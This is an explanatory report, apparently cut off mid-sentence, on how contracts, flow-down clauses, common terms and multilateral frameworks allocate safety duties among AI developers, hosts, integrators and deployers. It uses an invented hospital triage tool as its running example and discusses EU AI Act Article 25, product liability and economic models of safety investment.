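# Bilateral agreements and multilateral frameworks for allocating safety duties along the AI supply chain

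## The companies in an AI supply chain and the ways to bind them

An AI supply chain consists of the companies that handle an AI model between training and use, and the contracts between them. Most organisations that use AI buy a product from a firm that built it on another company's model, which often runs on a third company's servers. A contract governs each sale and can forbid certain uses, require one side to warn the other of faults, and specify who retests the product after a change. Such terms create safety duties, which are obligations meant to keep the finished system from harming people. Companies can set out these duties in bilateral agreements, which are contracts between two parties, or in a single agreement that several companies join.

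The AI supply chain is a network in which a company may be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations with ties to one another, from chip makers and investors to the businesses that use finished products. Most of the safety duties at issue arise in a smaller part of the network, where a trained model changes hands, and four roles are enough to describe that part.

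### Four roles and a triage tool

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses AI to help with triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. A *developer* trains a language model and first releases it. A *host*, in this case a cloud company, gives others access to the model for a fee. An *integrator* builds the model into a triage tool, which sends the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs to the model and displays a suggested level of urgency. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work. The developer has a contract with the host, the host has one with the integrator, and the integrator has one with the hospital. The hospital has no contract with the developer and may never have heard of the host.

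This example is invented, but companies do build hospital software this way. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer. Its maker buys a voice-recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate comments into the diagnostic report. A chain can be shorter if the developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the integrator may not need a host.

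Role names vary between documents, which can mislead anyone comparing contracts. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software industry group BSA, distinguishes developers, integrators and deployers but gives the host no separate role. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), uses "deployer" for the company that adapts the model, which this report calls the integrator, and "user" for the hospital.

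One company can have several roles in an AI supply chain. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) therefore sorts enterprises by activity and accepts that one enterprise may fall into more than one group. Cen and colleagues note that some cloud providers also train models and distribute applications. BSA gives the example of a security firm that is both developer and deployer because it develops software to monitor network traffic and runs it on its own systems. A company can also appear several times in the same chain. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) show a typical chain in which one provider supplies the infrastructure beneath an AI service, a separate AI service to another cloud company, and the infrastructure on which the finished application runs.

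A company cannot make a contract with itself, so if the cloud company in the triage example had also trained the model, there would be no agreement between developer and host. Any safety duty which that agreement would have contained would become a matter of internal policy, unless the company wrote it into its contract with the integrator. Roles can also change after signature. For instance, when an integrator retrains the model, Article 25 of the EU AI Act can make it the legal "provider" of a system that it did not originally make. Contracts can divide tasks, information rights and costs, but they cannot change a status that the law assigns based on the facts, as *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out.

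### Why no company sees the whole system

Each company's role lets it know some things about the AI system but not others. The table applies BSA's account and that of Reed and colleagues to the triage tool. The host's row is an extrapolation, since neither work treats the host separately.

| Role | What it is well placed to know | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, and the failures it found | That a hospital is sorting patients with the model |
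| Host | Who its direct customers are and how heavily they use the model | What the triage tool does with the model's answers |
| Integrator | Its own changes to the model and the design of the tool | The model's original training, and how nurses work with the tool |
| Deployer | Its patients, its staff and what happens after each suggestion | The model's training and known weaknesses |

Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the *accountability horizon*, the point in the chain beyond which a given company cannot see. Companies generally know whom they deal with directly and may know whom those partners deal with, but beyond that they may know nothing. The horizon lies in a different place for each company. Knowing a name does not remove it, since the hospital might learn who developed the model and still not know how that developer tested it. Typically, no single company controls the whole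 chain either.

A system prompt, for example, is a standing instruction that a company attaches to a model, which processes it along with whatever the user types. Several companies in a chain can each add one. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each organisation can see only its own additions, though all of them shape the output. The developer of the triage model might add an instruction to recommend a doctor whenever symptoms are unclear, while the integrator adds one to keep answers to a single line. A nurse would see their combined effect, but neither company would have seen both instructions.

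Reed and colleagues name three causes of ignorance about a risk, and the remedy depends on the cause. A supplier may know of a risk and not disclose it, most likely to protect commercial secrets. It may have created a risk without noticing. Or the risk may come from the way two companies' technologies interact, and stay hidden until somebody uses the system. For example, if the triage tool cuts off long notes and the model treats a short note as a sign of a mild complaint, each part may pass its own tests while the pair ranks some very ill patients too low. A duty to disclose helps in the first case but does little in the other two, where somebody has to find the risk by testing the assembled tool or monitoring it in use.

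### Four kinds of safety duty

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* lists many contract terms that a careful buyer might ask for, including permitted use, known limitations, the origin of data, validation results, model updates and incident notification. The safety terms in such lists cover four kinds of duty.

**Keeping to permitted uses.** The company that receives the model or tool agrees to limits on its use. These limits often come from an acceptable-use policy, which is a developer's or host's list of forbidden and restricted uses that a contract makes binding. In the triage example, the hospital might promise that a nurse will confirm every urgency level before it takes effect.

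**Handing over information.** Each company passes on what the next one needs for safe use, such as test results, known weaknesses and notice of coming changes. The developer needs to tell the integrator, through the host, that the model handles children's symptoms badly. Some information also has to go the other way, because a developer can't test the model for emergency medicine without knowing that a hospital will use it.

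**Reporting incidents.** When something goes wrong, or nearly does, the company that notices tells the others. Brown stresses that deployers need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. If nurses find that the tool keeps ranking chest pain in older women as minor, the hospital has the evidence, but the cause may lie in the model.

**Testing or correcting the system.** Somebody has to test the system before use and after changes, and repair, restrict or withdraw it when it fails. Different companies may do these tasks. The developer can retrain the model, but only the integrator can switch the triage tool back to an earlier version, and the hospital can always return to triage by nurses alone.

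The same buyers' lists also include audit rights, compensation and the right to end a contract. These are ways to enforce the four duties, and their value depends on who holds them against whom.

### Privity, third-party rights, flow-down and accession

*Privity* is the rule that, in general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. In the US Supreme Court case *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), a restaurant worker had agreed to take disputes with the employer to private arbitration instead of court. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had not signed the agreement, so it could still sue. The court said it goes without saying that a contract "cannot bind a nonparty". In the triage example, the developer's contract with the host may forbid use without a nurse. If the hospital then lets the tool work alone, the developer has no contract claim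 against the hospital, because the two never made an agreement. The hospital also cannot sue the developer under the developer's contract with the host. Other branches of law, such as negligence, may still give one of them a claim.

*Third-party rights* are an exception to the first half of the rule, because they let an outsider enforce a term that two other parties agreed. In England, the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* gives an outsider this right if the contract expressly grants it, or if the term purports to benefit the outsider and nothing in the contract shows that the parties meant otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the outsider need not exist when the parties sign, and the parties may attach conditions to the right, such as requiring the outsider to go to arbitration. The contract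 between integrator and hospital could therefore state that "the developer of any model inside the tool" may enforce the limits on use against the hospital, even though the developer signed nothing. This would give the developer a right but no duty, so the hospital still could not demand a repair from the developer.

A *flow-down clause* places duties on companies further along the chain by obliging a party to put stated duties into its own contracts with the next party. The term is common in US government contracting, where, as RSM explains in *Understanding flowdowns in government contracting*, a company with a federal contract must pass certain clauses on to its subcontractors, some word for word and others only in part. The developer of the triage model could require the host to demand incident reports from every integrator, and to make each integrator demand them from its own customers.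 The duty binds only companies that sign a contract containing it. If the integrator leaves the clause out of its contract with the hospital, the hospital owes no reports, and the host has a claim only against the integrator.

The "down" in "flow-down" can mislead, because duties can pass in either direction along the supply chain. In government contracting, they pass from the buyer to its suppliers, whereas a developer's limits on use pass from the supplier to its customers. A hospital can also start a flow-down towards its suppliers by requiring the integrator to obtain test results from the host, and to have the host obtain them from the developer.

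*Accession* means joining an existing instrument by signing it or filing a notice. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021), which contains standard clauses for sending personal data out of the EU, offers a short model in its optional "docking clause". If the existing parties consent, a newcomer can join by filling in an appendix and signing an annex. It then has the rights and obligations of the role it signed up for, but none from before it joined. If the four companies in the triage example had signed one agreement, a second hospital could join as a deployer the same way and would owe incident reports from the day it joined.

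### Three structures

Companies can use these tools to build three basic structures. To see how they differ, suppose the hospital discovers the fault involving chest pain.

In a *chain of agreements*, each bilateral contract carries over duties from the one before. The hospital reports the fault to the integrator, the integrator to the host, and the host to the developer, if each contract contains a reporting duty. The three contracts may define an incident differently and set different deadlines.

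*Common terms* are standard wording that many separate bilateral agreements adopt. The parties still report a fault along the same route, but with the same definition and deadline at every step. Privity still applies because the hospital and the developer have no contract with each other, even though they have agreed to identical wording. Such terms already exist for AI. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) mentions model clauses for public buyers, drafted with the European Commission's support, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law. The AI Act encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary terms of this sort, but the Office had not published any by November 2026.

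A *multilateral framework* is a single agreement that several members of the supply chain join, under which each owes duties to the others or to a common body. The hospital can report the fault straight to the developer, or to a body that alerts every member, because it has promised to report faults and the others have promised to act on the reports they receive. The members also have to agree on matters that a two-party contract can omit, such as who may join and how to amend the text once twenty companies have signed it.

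Real arrangements mix the three approaches. The European Commission's data clauses are common terms. Companies pick the module that fits their roles and may add to the text but not contradict it. The clauses also give third-party rights to the people whose data the companies transfer. With some exceptions, a recipient that wants to pass the data to another company outside the EU must get that company to accept the clauses too, much like a flow-down. More than two parties can join, so the clauses can also serve as a small multilateral agreement. The companies behind the triage tool could likewise keep prices and limits on use in their three contracts and join a framework that covers only incident reports.

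Here, "multilateral" refers to the number of companies in an agreement. Four companies in one city that sign a single agreement on incident reports have a multilateral framework, even if no government takes part. In diplomacy, the word usually describes dealings among several states. Governments do issue joint guidance on AI, such as the OECD's, but it is voluntary and creates no contract between a developer and a hospital.

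## Deciding which company should carry which duty

Before anyone drafts a contract, somebody has to decide which company will carry each safety duty. A simple method is to draw a table with the duties down the side and the four roles across the top, then ask for each duty which company knows about the danger, which can act on it, and which can prevent the harm most cheaply.

The question about cost comes from the economics of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the principle that the party able to reduce expected harm at the lowest cost should bear the liability for it. But most rows need more than one entry, because several companies can often each make the same harm less likely, and a company that bears no liability has a reason to spend too little on prevention.

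Legal scholars use similar tests. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes that courts consider each company's expertise, when precautions would be most efficient, and whether a component supplier should have foreseen the use that caused harm. Teichmann's criteria in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) are control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Foreseeability can change an entry in the table. For example, a developer that advertises its model to hospitals has less excuse for not testing it on medical notes than one that didn't know a hospital was using its model.

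### A table for the triage tool

The hospital knows best whether its nurses follow the rule that a nurse must confirm every urgency level. It also has some control, because it can train and supervise them, but the integrator can design the tool so that no level takes effect until a nurse presses a button. The button is cheaper than supervision, since the integrator builds it once for all its customers, while each hospital would have to supervise every shift. The integrator should therefore carry the main duty, and the hospital a smaller one to make sure that nurses read the suggestion before they press the button.

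The three questions can also have different companies as their answers. With the chest-pain fault, the hospital has the evidence but cannot retrain the model. Contracts can transfer knowledge more easily than control, because a report can reach the developer within a day but a hospital will not acquire the means to retrain a language model. In such cases, the company that knows about the problem should have a duty to inform the company able to fix it, which should then have a duty to act.

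| Duty | Developer | Host | Integrator | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to permitted uses | States which medical uses the model is unfit for | Suspends customers that break the limits | Main duty: blocks any level that no nurse has confirmed | Trains nurses to check before they confirm |
| Handing over information | Main duty for the model: test results, known failures, coming updates | Forwards the developer's notices | Main duty for the tool: instructions, limits, design changes | Describes its patients and how its staff work |
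| Reporting incidents | Warns other customers if the fault lies in the model | Forwards reports and discloses its own faults | Traces the cause | Main duty: records and reports wrong rankings |
| Testing | Tests the model before release and after updates | Confirms which version it is running | Main duty: tests the assembled tool | Tries the tool on its own patients' records |
| Correcting | Retrains the model | Keeps the previous version available | Main duty: restores an earlier version or adds a safeguard | Returns to triage by nurses alone |

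A table for one product can miss dangers that arise when products interact. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors around surgery. One estimates each patient's risk before the operation, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor releases a routine update that improves accuracy for older patients. The alarm system then receives scores outside the range on which its maker validated it, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. No vendor has an obvious reason to test the combination. Only the hospital sees all four systems, so it needs advance notice of changes from every vendor and either the skill to test the systems together or a contractor to do it.

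### Who counts as the provider

The parties cannot fill in every cell as they like. For AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, most duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, keep records, achieve suitable accuracy, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes emergency patient triage, so the integrator in the example is the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

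Article 25 deals with companies that take over a system that someone else made. The European Union amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The amended text, which appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, gives three ways in which an integrator, a deployer or another third party can become the provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The hospital would do this if it offered the triage tool to other hospitals under its own brand.
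- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. This means a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system outside the high-risk class so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that had no triage tool and set up a general chat assistant to rank patients would fall under this rule, even if it changed no code.

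The boundary of what counts as a substantial modification is uncertain. Schnurr considers a shop chain that buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then feeds it staff records to judge promotions and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the chain only retrains the tool on newer applications or adjusts the scoring weights through a menu the vendor supplied. It depends largely on the scope of the original provider's conformity assessment, since changes anticipated there may not count. A buyer that expects to adjust a system should therefore ask to see the scope of that assessment before signing.

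### What the original provider still owes

Once another company becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for the specific system, but Article 25(2) requires it to help the new provider. The 2024 text already required it to cooperate closely and to supply necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The amendment specifies that, where relevant, the original provider must give the new provider technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

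The original provider is exempt from all of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2024 text contained the same exception. If the maker of the chat assistant had ruled out high-risk use, the hospital that used it for triage anyway would have the provider's duties but no right to the maker's help under Article 25(2).

It is still unclear how explicit the exclusion must be. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on a closely related point in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft covers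 how systems are classified, so it does not settle what Article 25(2) requires. Schnurr asks for guidance on where a provider must state the exclusion and whether the provider must also add technical safeguards.

Schnurr also finds that the Act does not directly require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider about its changes. A developer or integrator that wants to know about them has to ask for notice in its contract.

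### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies parts of it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the triage tool, the integrator needs such an agreement with the host. The original wording, which myctrl.tools reproduces, covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The amended version adds "AI model" to the list, making clear that models count.

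The paragraph exempts those who make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who publishes a free program for formatting medical notes therefore does not need an agreement with the integrator, but a developer that releases a general-purpose open-weight model is still covered by the paragraph. It is less clear whether a free specialised model, such as one that only reads X-rays, is exempt, because the amended duty lists models separately from components, while the exemption's list still omits models. The express exclusion of general-purpose models suggests that specialised ones still qualify for the exemption.

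*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) concludes that a supplier covered by Article 25(4) cannot waive it by contract. The parties can still decide how to cooperate, as long as their arrangement lets the provider comply. A supplier may also refuse requests that don't help the provider meet a specific duty. Schnurr suggests that the more a part influences the system's risks, the more the provider should be able to ask about it. On that view, the integrator could demand the model's error rates for children's symptoms, but would have a weaker claim to details of the host's billing software.

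In the triage example, the integrator buys the model through the host and has no contract with the developer. Schnurr argues that only suppliers with a direct contract should owe duties under Article 25(4). Any help from the developer would then depend on its contract with the host. Article 25(4) also lacks an exclusion like the one in Article 25(2), so it is unclear whether a company that has forbidden high-risk use must still assist when someone builds its system into a high-risk product. Schnurr would generally let a clear prohibition release a supplier from the duty, unless the supplier markets its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepts them.

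Companies have some time to settle these points. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A triage tool that is also a medical device may come under that later date.

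The July amendment still lets the AI Office decide whether to publish model terms for supplier agreements, and companies have none yet. The existing clauses are for public buyers. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the March 2025 edition as two non-binding templates, one for high-risk systems and one for others. A public hospital could use them when it buys the triage tool, but they do not cover the integrator's purchase of the model.

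### Duties that a contract cannot remove

A contract cannot change who counts as the provider, so it cannot remove the provider's duties. Under Article 25, companies can allocate the duties differently by contract only in the case of rebranding.

Deployers also have duties under the AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current wording. A hospital that uses a system listed in Annex III to help make decisions about patients must tell those patients that it does. If the hospital is a public body or a private provider of public services, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment covers how and how often the hospital will use the system, which groups it may harm, how staff will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The hospital must then notify the authority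 of the results. The duty remains with the hospital even if it draws on an assessment the integrator has already made or pays the integrator for help.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep documentation for the companies that build on those models, and a voluntary EU code of practice helps developers meet this duty. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these developers, including with fines. Contracts can add to these duties, for example by giving the hospital a right to test results that would go only to the integrator under the Act.

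Product liability law sets another limit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. According to the website agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a person who suffers harm can claim the full loss from any one of the liable companies, which divide the cost among themselves in separate proceedings. If the triage tool injures a patient because of a defect in the model, the patient could sue the integrator for the full loss, and the integrator would have to recover the developer's share.

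No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the patient. But a contract can determine who ultimately bears the cost, so the developer's promise to compensate the integrator may be worth more than a long list of disclaimers. The patient must still prove the case, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cautions that product liability rules are difficult to apply to the provider of a defective model.

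### How one company's duty changes what the others spend

A duty on one company can also lead another to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a mathematical model of two companies. A developer first brings a model to some level of safety, *s*₀. An integrator then raises it to a final level, *s*₁. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue in a fixed proportion, with a share *δ* for the developer. Their profits are:

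- developer: *δrs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²
- integrator: (1 − *δ*)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of each company's work. The costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the integrator's product or both.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no minimum, each company adds safety until another unit would cost more than the half-unit of revenue the company would receive from it. The developer and the integrator each contribute 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50.

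Now the regulator requires the integrator's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the companies would have achieved without the rule. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the integrator will do all the work to avoid the penalty. That work costs the integrator 0.240 and its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer loses a little revenue but saves its entire safety budget. The final product is less safe than it would have been with no rule. The table applies the same formulas to two stricter rules.

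| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the integrator | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the integrator | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule for the integrator alone makes the product safer, but the developer takes all the profit. Minimum safety levels for both companies double the product's safety and leave both better off than with no rule. An informal promise would not achieve this, because the integrator moves last and would gain by doing less than it had agreed once the developer had paid for its part. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a "commitment device". A contract might have the same effect if it set a measurable standard for each company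 and the companies could enforce it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some minimum just below the unregulated level will backfire under any revenue split that gives each company a share, but a minimum at or above that level cannot. They also simulated 49,686 games in which companies invest in both performance and safety, and found backfiring again when a weak rule applied mainly to the integrator.

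These results depend on the strong assumptions that each company knows the other's costs and cares only about profit, that customers reward safety, and that the regulator can measure safety exactly. They also assume that the two companies deal with each other only once, so neither has a reputation to protect.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing companies, the integrators. In the model, safety comes from additional training data, and the integrators bear the cost of accidents. When the developer invests more in safety, the integrators invest less, but total investment does not fall. A minimum standard for the integrators never reduces the developer's investment and may raise it. The developer can still invest less than would be best for the industry, because its fees capture only part of the benefit to the integrators.

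Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and to the fact that it doesn't directly model competition and bargaining. The models also differ in when the companies bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on revenue shares before the developer invests, so the developer gains nothing from saving the integrator work. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate fees afterwards, so a developer that has saved its customers work can charge more. This suggests that a contract that fixes the price in advance should also specify the developer's safety work, since the developer will not earn more for doing it.

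Tsoy's model is also limited because it assumes that integrators are similar and enforcement is perfect, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. Neither model uses data from real AI contracts, so they can show how a one-sided duty might go wrong but not how often it does.

### The dispute over matching duties to roles

Industry groups want the law to base each company's duties on its role. BSA argues in its June 2026 position paper that companies can carry out only the duties they have the information and access for, and that customers are safer when the best-placed company acts. It points to privacy law, which separates companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on another company's instructions. A panel that ACT | The App Association moderated in September 2025 discussed a similar idea, in which accountability shifts with each party's knowledge and ability to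 reduce risks.

Critics worry about letting the stronger company define each company's role. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that software providers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, which undermines safety when users lack practical control. Their source is the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which concerns software in general. It supports a warning about AI contracts but does not show that developers already use them to shift risk management onto users.

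BSA's own examples show how the shift could happen. It expects the developer of a foundation model to be able to describe problems with the model's design and training. It considers the deployer best placed to check that the use is appropriate, arrange human oversight, review outputs, receive complaints and assess real-world conditions. Each duty is reasonable on its own, but together they could leave the hospital with most of the work. Some of these duties would go to a different company on the basis of cost. For example, the integrator can build the confirmation button once for every hospital. Similarly, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that developers can prevent a model from producing prohibited content more reliably than each downstream company could with its own safeguards.

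What a company knows also depends partly on its contracts. Some of the gaps in knowledge between the four roles exist only because nobody has to report a use or disclose a weakness. BSA treats such gaps mainly as a reason to limit duties. Where a short report would easily close the gap, requiring the report makes more sense than limiting the duty.

Demanding too much of suppliers also carries risks. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk fields if their duties are uncertain or excessive, and that too many broad requests could delay the important ones. Patients would lose out if developers withdrew useful models from medicine. Schnurr wrote both papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a project that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, although the views are Schnurr's own. The concern is plausible, especially for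 small suppliers, but it is a prediction rather than evidence that suppliers have left.

The dispute is easier to resolve for a particular clause than in general. Suppose the triage contract makes the hospital responsible for catching wrong urgency levels. The hospital can do this if it also receives a list of the model's known failure modes, records of past suggestions and the right to switch the tool off without a penalty. Without these, the blame for a mistake will probably fall on a nurse who had only a few seconds and a single line of text to go on.

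## Comparing the structures before drafting

Once each duty has an owner, the companies must choose a structure to connect them. The hospital could obtain its list of the model's failure modes through a chain of agreements, common terms or a multilateral framework, but the three differ in cost and reliability. Five tests help compare them: how many agreements the structure needs, whether a term passes intact through the whole supply chain, how fast the companies can amend it, who can enforce it, and who has the bargaining power to set its content.

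The table applies the tests to an illustrative market with 4 developers, 3 hosts, 20 integrators and 500 deployers.

| Test | Chain of agreements | Common terms | Multilateral framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agreements | 1,552 | 1,552 with the same wording | 527 accessions, on top of the sales contracts |
| Survival of a term | Falls with every link | Falls more slowly, because companies copy a fixed text | Complete among members, nil among outsiders |
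| Speed of amendment | One contract at a time | The same, unless contracts adopt the latest version automatically | One decision, which a single member can block if it must be unanimous |
| Who can enforce | The other party to each contract | The same, plus any outsider to whom the text gives rights | Any member, or a common body |
| Who has bargaining power | The stronger company in each pair | Whoever writes the text | Members whose consent the others need |

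### Counting the agreements

Suppose that every host carries every developer's models, each integrator uses two hosts, and each deployer buys from three integrators. The chain then has 1,552 agreements, with 4 × 3 = 12 between developers and hosts, 20 × 2 = 40 between hosts and integrators, and 500 × 3 = 1,500 between integrators and deployers.

A deployer that wanted a direct contract with every company upstream could need ten: three with its integrators, up to three with hosts and four with developers. For 500 deployers, the total could reach 5,000 contracts. A multilateral framework needs 527 accessions, one for each company. If a fifth developer entered the market, it would need one accession under the framework, three new agreements in the chain, or up to 500 direct contracts with deployers.

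The count overstates the framework's advantage, because the companies would still need their 1,552 sales contracts to set prices and other commercial terms. The chain also takes less work than the count suggests. Most deployers probably accept an integrator's standard terms, so the 1,500 contracts would require fewer than 1,500 negotiations.

A single text has a less obvious drawback, which Thompson and Verdier analyse for treaties between states in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. They start from the usual argument for one negotiation, that 100 states would otherwise need 4,950 separate deals to cover every pair. But a founder that offers everyone the same deal has to make it attractive enough for the most reluctant member. The others then receive more than they needed to join, and Thompson and Verdier call this excess the "member surplus".

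Suppose a developer wants all 20 integrators to retest their products after each model update and offers discounts in return. The work costs 16 of them €10,000 a year and the other four €50,000. The table compares three ways to arrange this, with each negotiation costing either €20,000 or €200,000.

| Arrangement | Discounts | Negotiations | Total at €20,000 each | Total at €200,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
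| One text for all 20 | €1,000,000 | 1 | €1,020,000 | €1,200,000 |
| 20 separate deals | €360,000 | 20 | €760,000 | €4,360,000 |
| One text for 16, separate deals for 4 | €360,000 | 5 | €460,000 | €1,360,000 |

The mixture is cheapest until a negotiation costs more than €160,000. Thompson and Verdier likewise find that mixtures work best when both negotiation costs and the member surplus are high, although the founder may then prefer to leave out the most expensive members. They also expect the uniform part to be shallow, with the demanding duties in separate deals. They assume the founder can pay others to join, so their argument applies to AI companies only where one of them has something to offer, such as a discount or early access to a model.

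Uniform duties can also make some products less safe. In an example by Laufer and colleagues with one developer and integrators in three fields, setting the same minimum safety level for all the integrators made two of the three products less safe than setting no minimum. Adding a minimum for the developer avoided this.

### How terms get lost or delayed along a chain

In a chain, a term has to appear in every contract between the company that wants it and the company that must follow it. Suppose each of the three contracts between the triage model's developer and the hospital has a 90% chance of containing the rule that a nurse must confirm every urgency level. The chance that all three contain it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. At 70% per contract, it is 34%. With 500 such chains, each ending at a different hospital, about 135 hospitals would not owe the duty in the first case and about 330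 in the second. These rates are illustrative, but researchers have measured the loss of terms in the licences of open-weight models.

The multiplication assumes that the links are independent, meaning that an omission in one contract doesn't change the chance of an omission in the next. But a careful host may insist on careful integrators, so that omissions are concentrated in fewer chains and more chains stay intact. Without the assumption, a rate of 90% per link could mean that the rule survives in anywhere from 70% to 90% of chains. Losses can also come in clusters, because a host that leaves the rule out of its standard contract leaves it out for all its customers.

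Common terms make each link more reliable. If standard wording raised the rate to 99% per contract, 97% of chains would keep the rule. A framework has no intermediate links, but it covers only the hospitals that join. If 73% joined, it would reach about the same share of hospitals as the chain does at 90% per link.

Research on manufacturing suggests that the far end of a supply chain deserves the most attention. *On the riskiness of lower‐tier suppliers* examined the networks of three multinationals with strong reputations for sustainability, including 22 suppliers beyond their direct ones. Many of these handled environmental and labour problems passively, and they were the riskiest suppliers, but multinationals rarely engage with them. The sample is small and the duties run from buyers to suppliers, but an AI developer faces a similar problem with hospitals it has never dealt with.

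A new term also takes time to pass down the supply chain. If companies can change each contract only at its yearly renewal, and the renewal dates are random, the average wait at each link is six months. If each company waits for its supplier to impose the term before passing it on, the term takes 18 months on average to get through three contracts, and almost three years at worst. If the developer instead announced the change in advance and every company added it at its next renewal, the last of the three contracts would include it after nine months on average, assuming the renewal dates are independent.

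Common terms can be updated even faster if each contract adopts "the current version" of a published text, because one edit then changes every contract on the same day. The companies are then agreeing to changes they have not seen, so they need to trust whoever edits the text or have a right to leave.

### Sending information directly or link by link

A direct link between distant companies would avoid these losses and delays. In the June 2026 paper on information sharing, Schnurr considers two designs for the help that Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to give the provider of a high-risk system. In the first, every supplier sends information directly to the provider. In the second, called sequential, each company collects information from its own suppliers and passes it on.

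Schnurr uses "bilateral" for the direct design, which links parties that may be far apart in the chain, such as the integrator of the triage tool and the developer. This can confuse readers of contracts, because it is the sequential design that relies on ordinary bilateral agreements between neighbours.

Schnurr prefers the sequential design, although Article 25(4) on its face favours the direct one because it mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers. A provider cannot sign a contract with a supplier it cannot identify, or with one that does not know where its product ends up. The problem is worst for AI agents that call outside web services while they run, because the connection may not exist until the agent makes it. The sequential design also uses what each company already knows about its own suppliers, adapts when a supplier changes, and relies on relationships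 that both sides have a commercial reason to maintain.

The number of contracts is a weaker argument, at least in the illustrative market. If all 20 integrators had agreements with all four developers, they would add a manageable 80 contracts to their 40 with hosts. Finding distant suppliers and persuading them to sign is harder. The weakness of the sequential design is that it depends on every contract in the chain. If each of two contracts has a 90% chance of producing a usable answer, the integrator gets what it needs from the developer 81% of the time. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not address duties between suppliers further up the chain, and that cooperation may break down when a serious incident makes it most necessary.

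The paper proposes different channels depending on how sensitive the information is:

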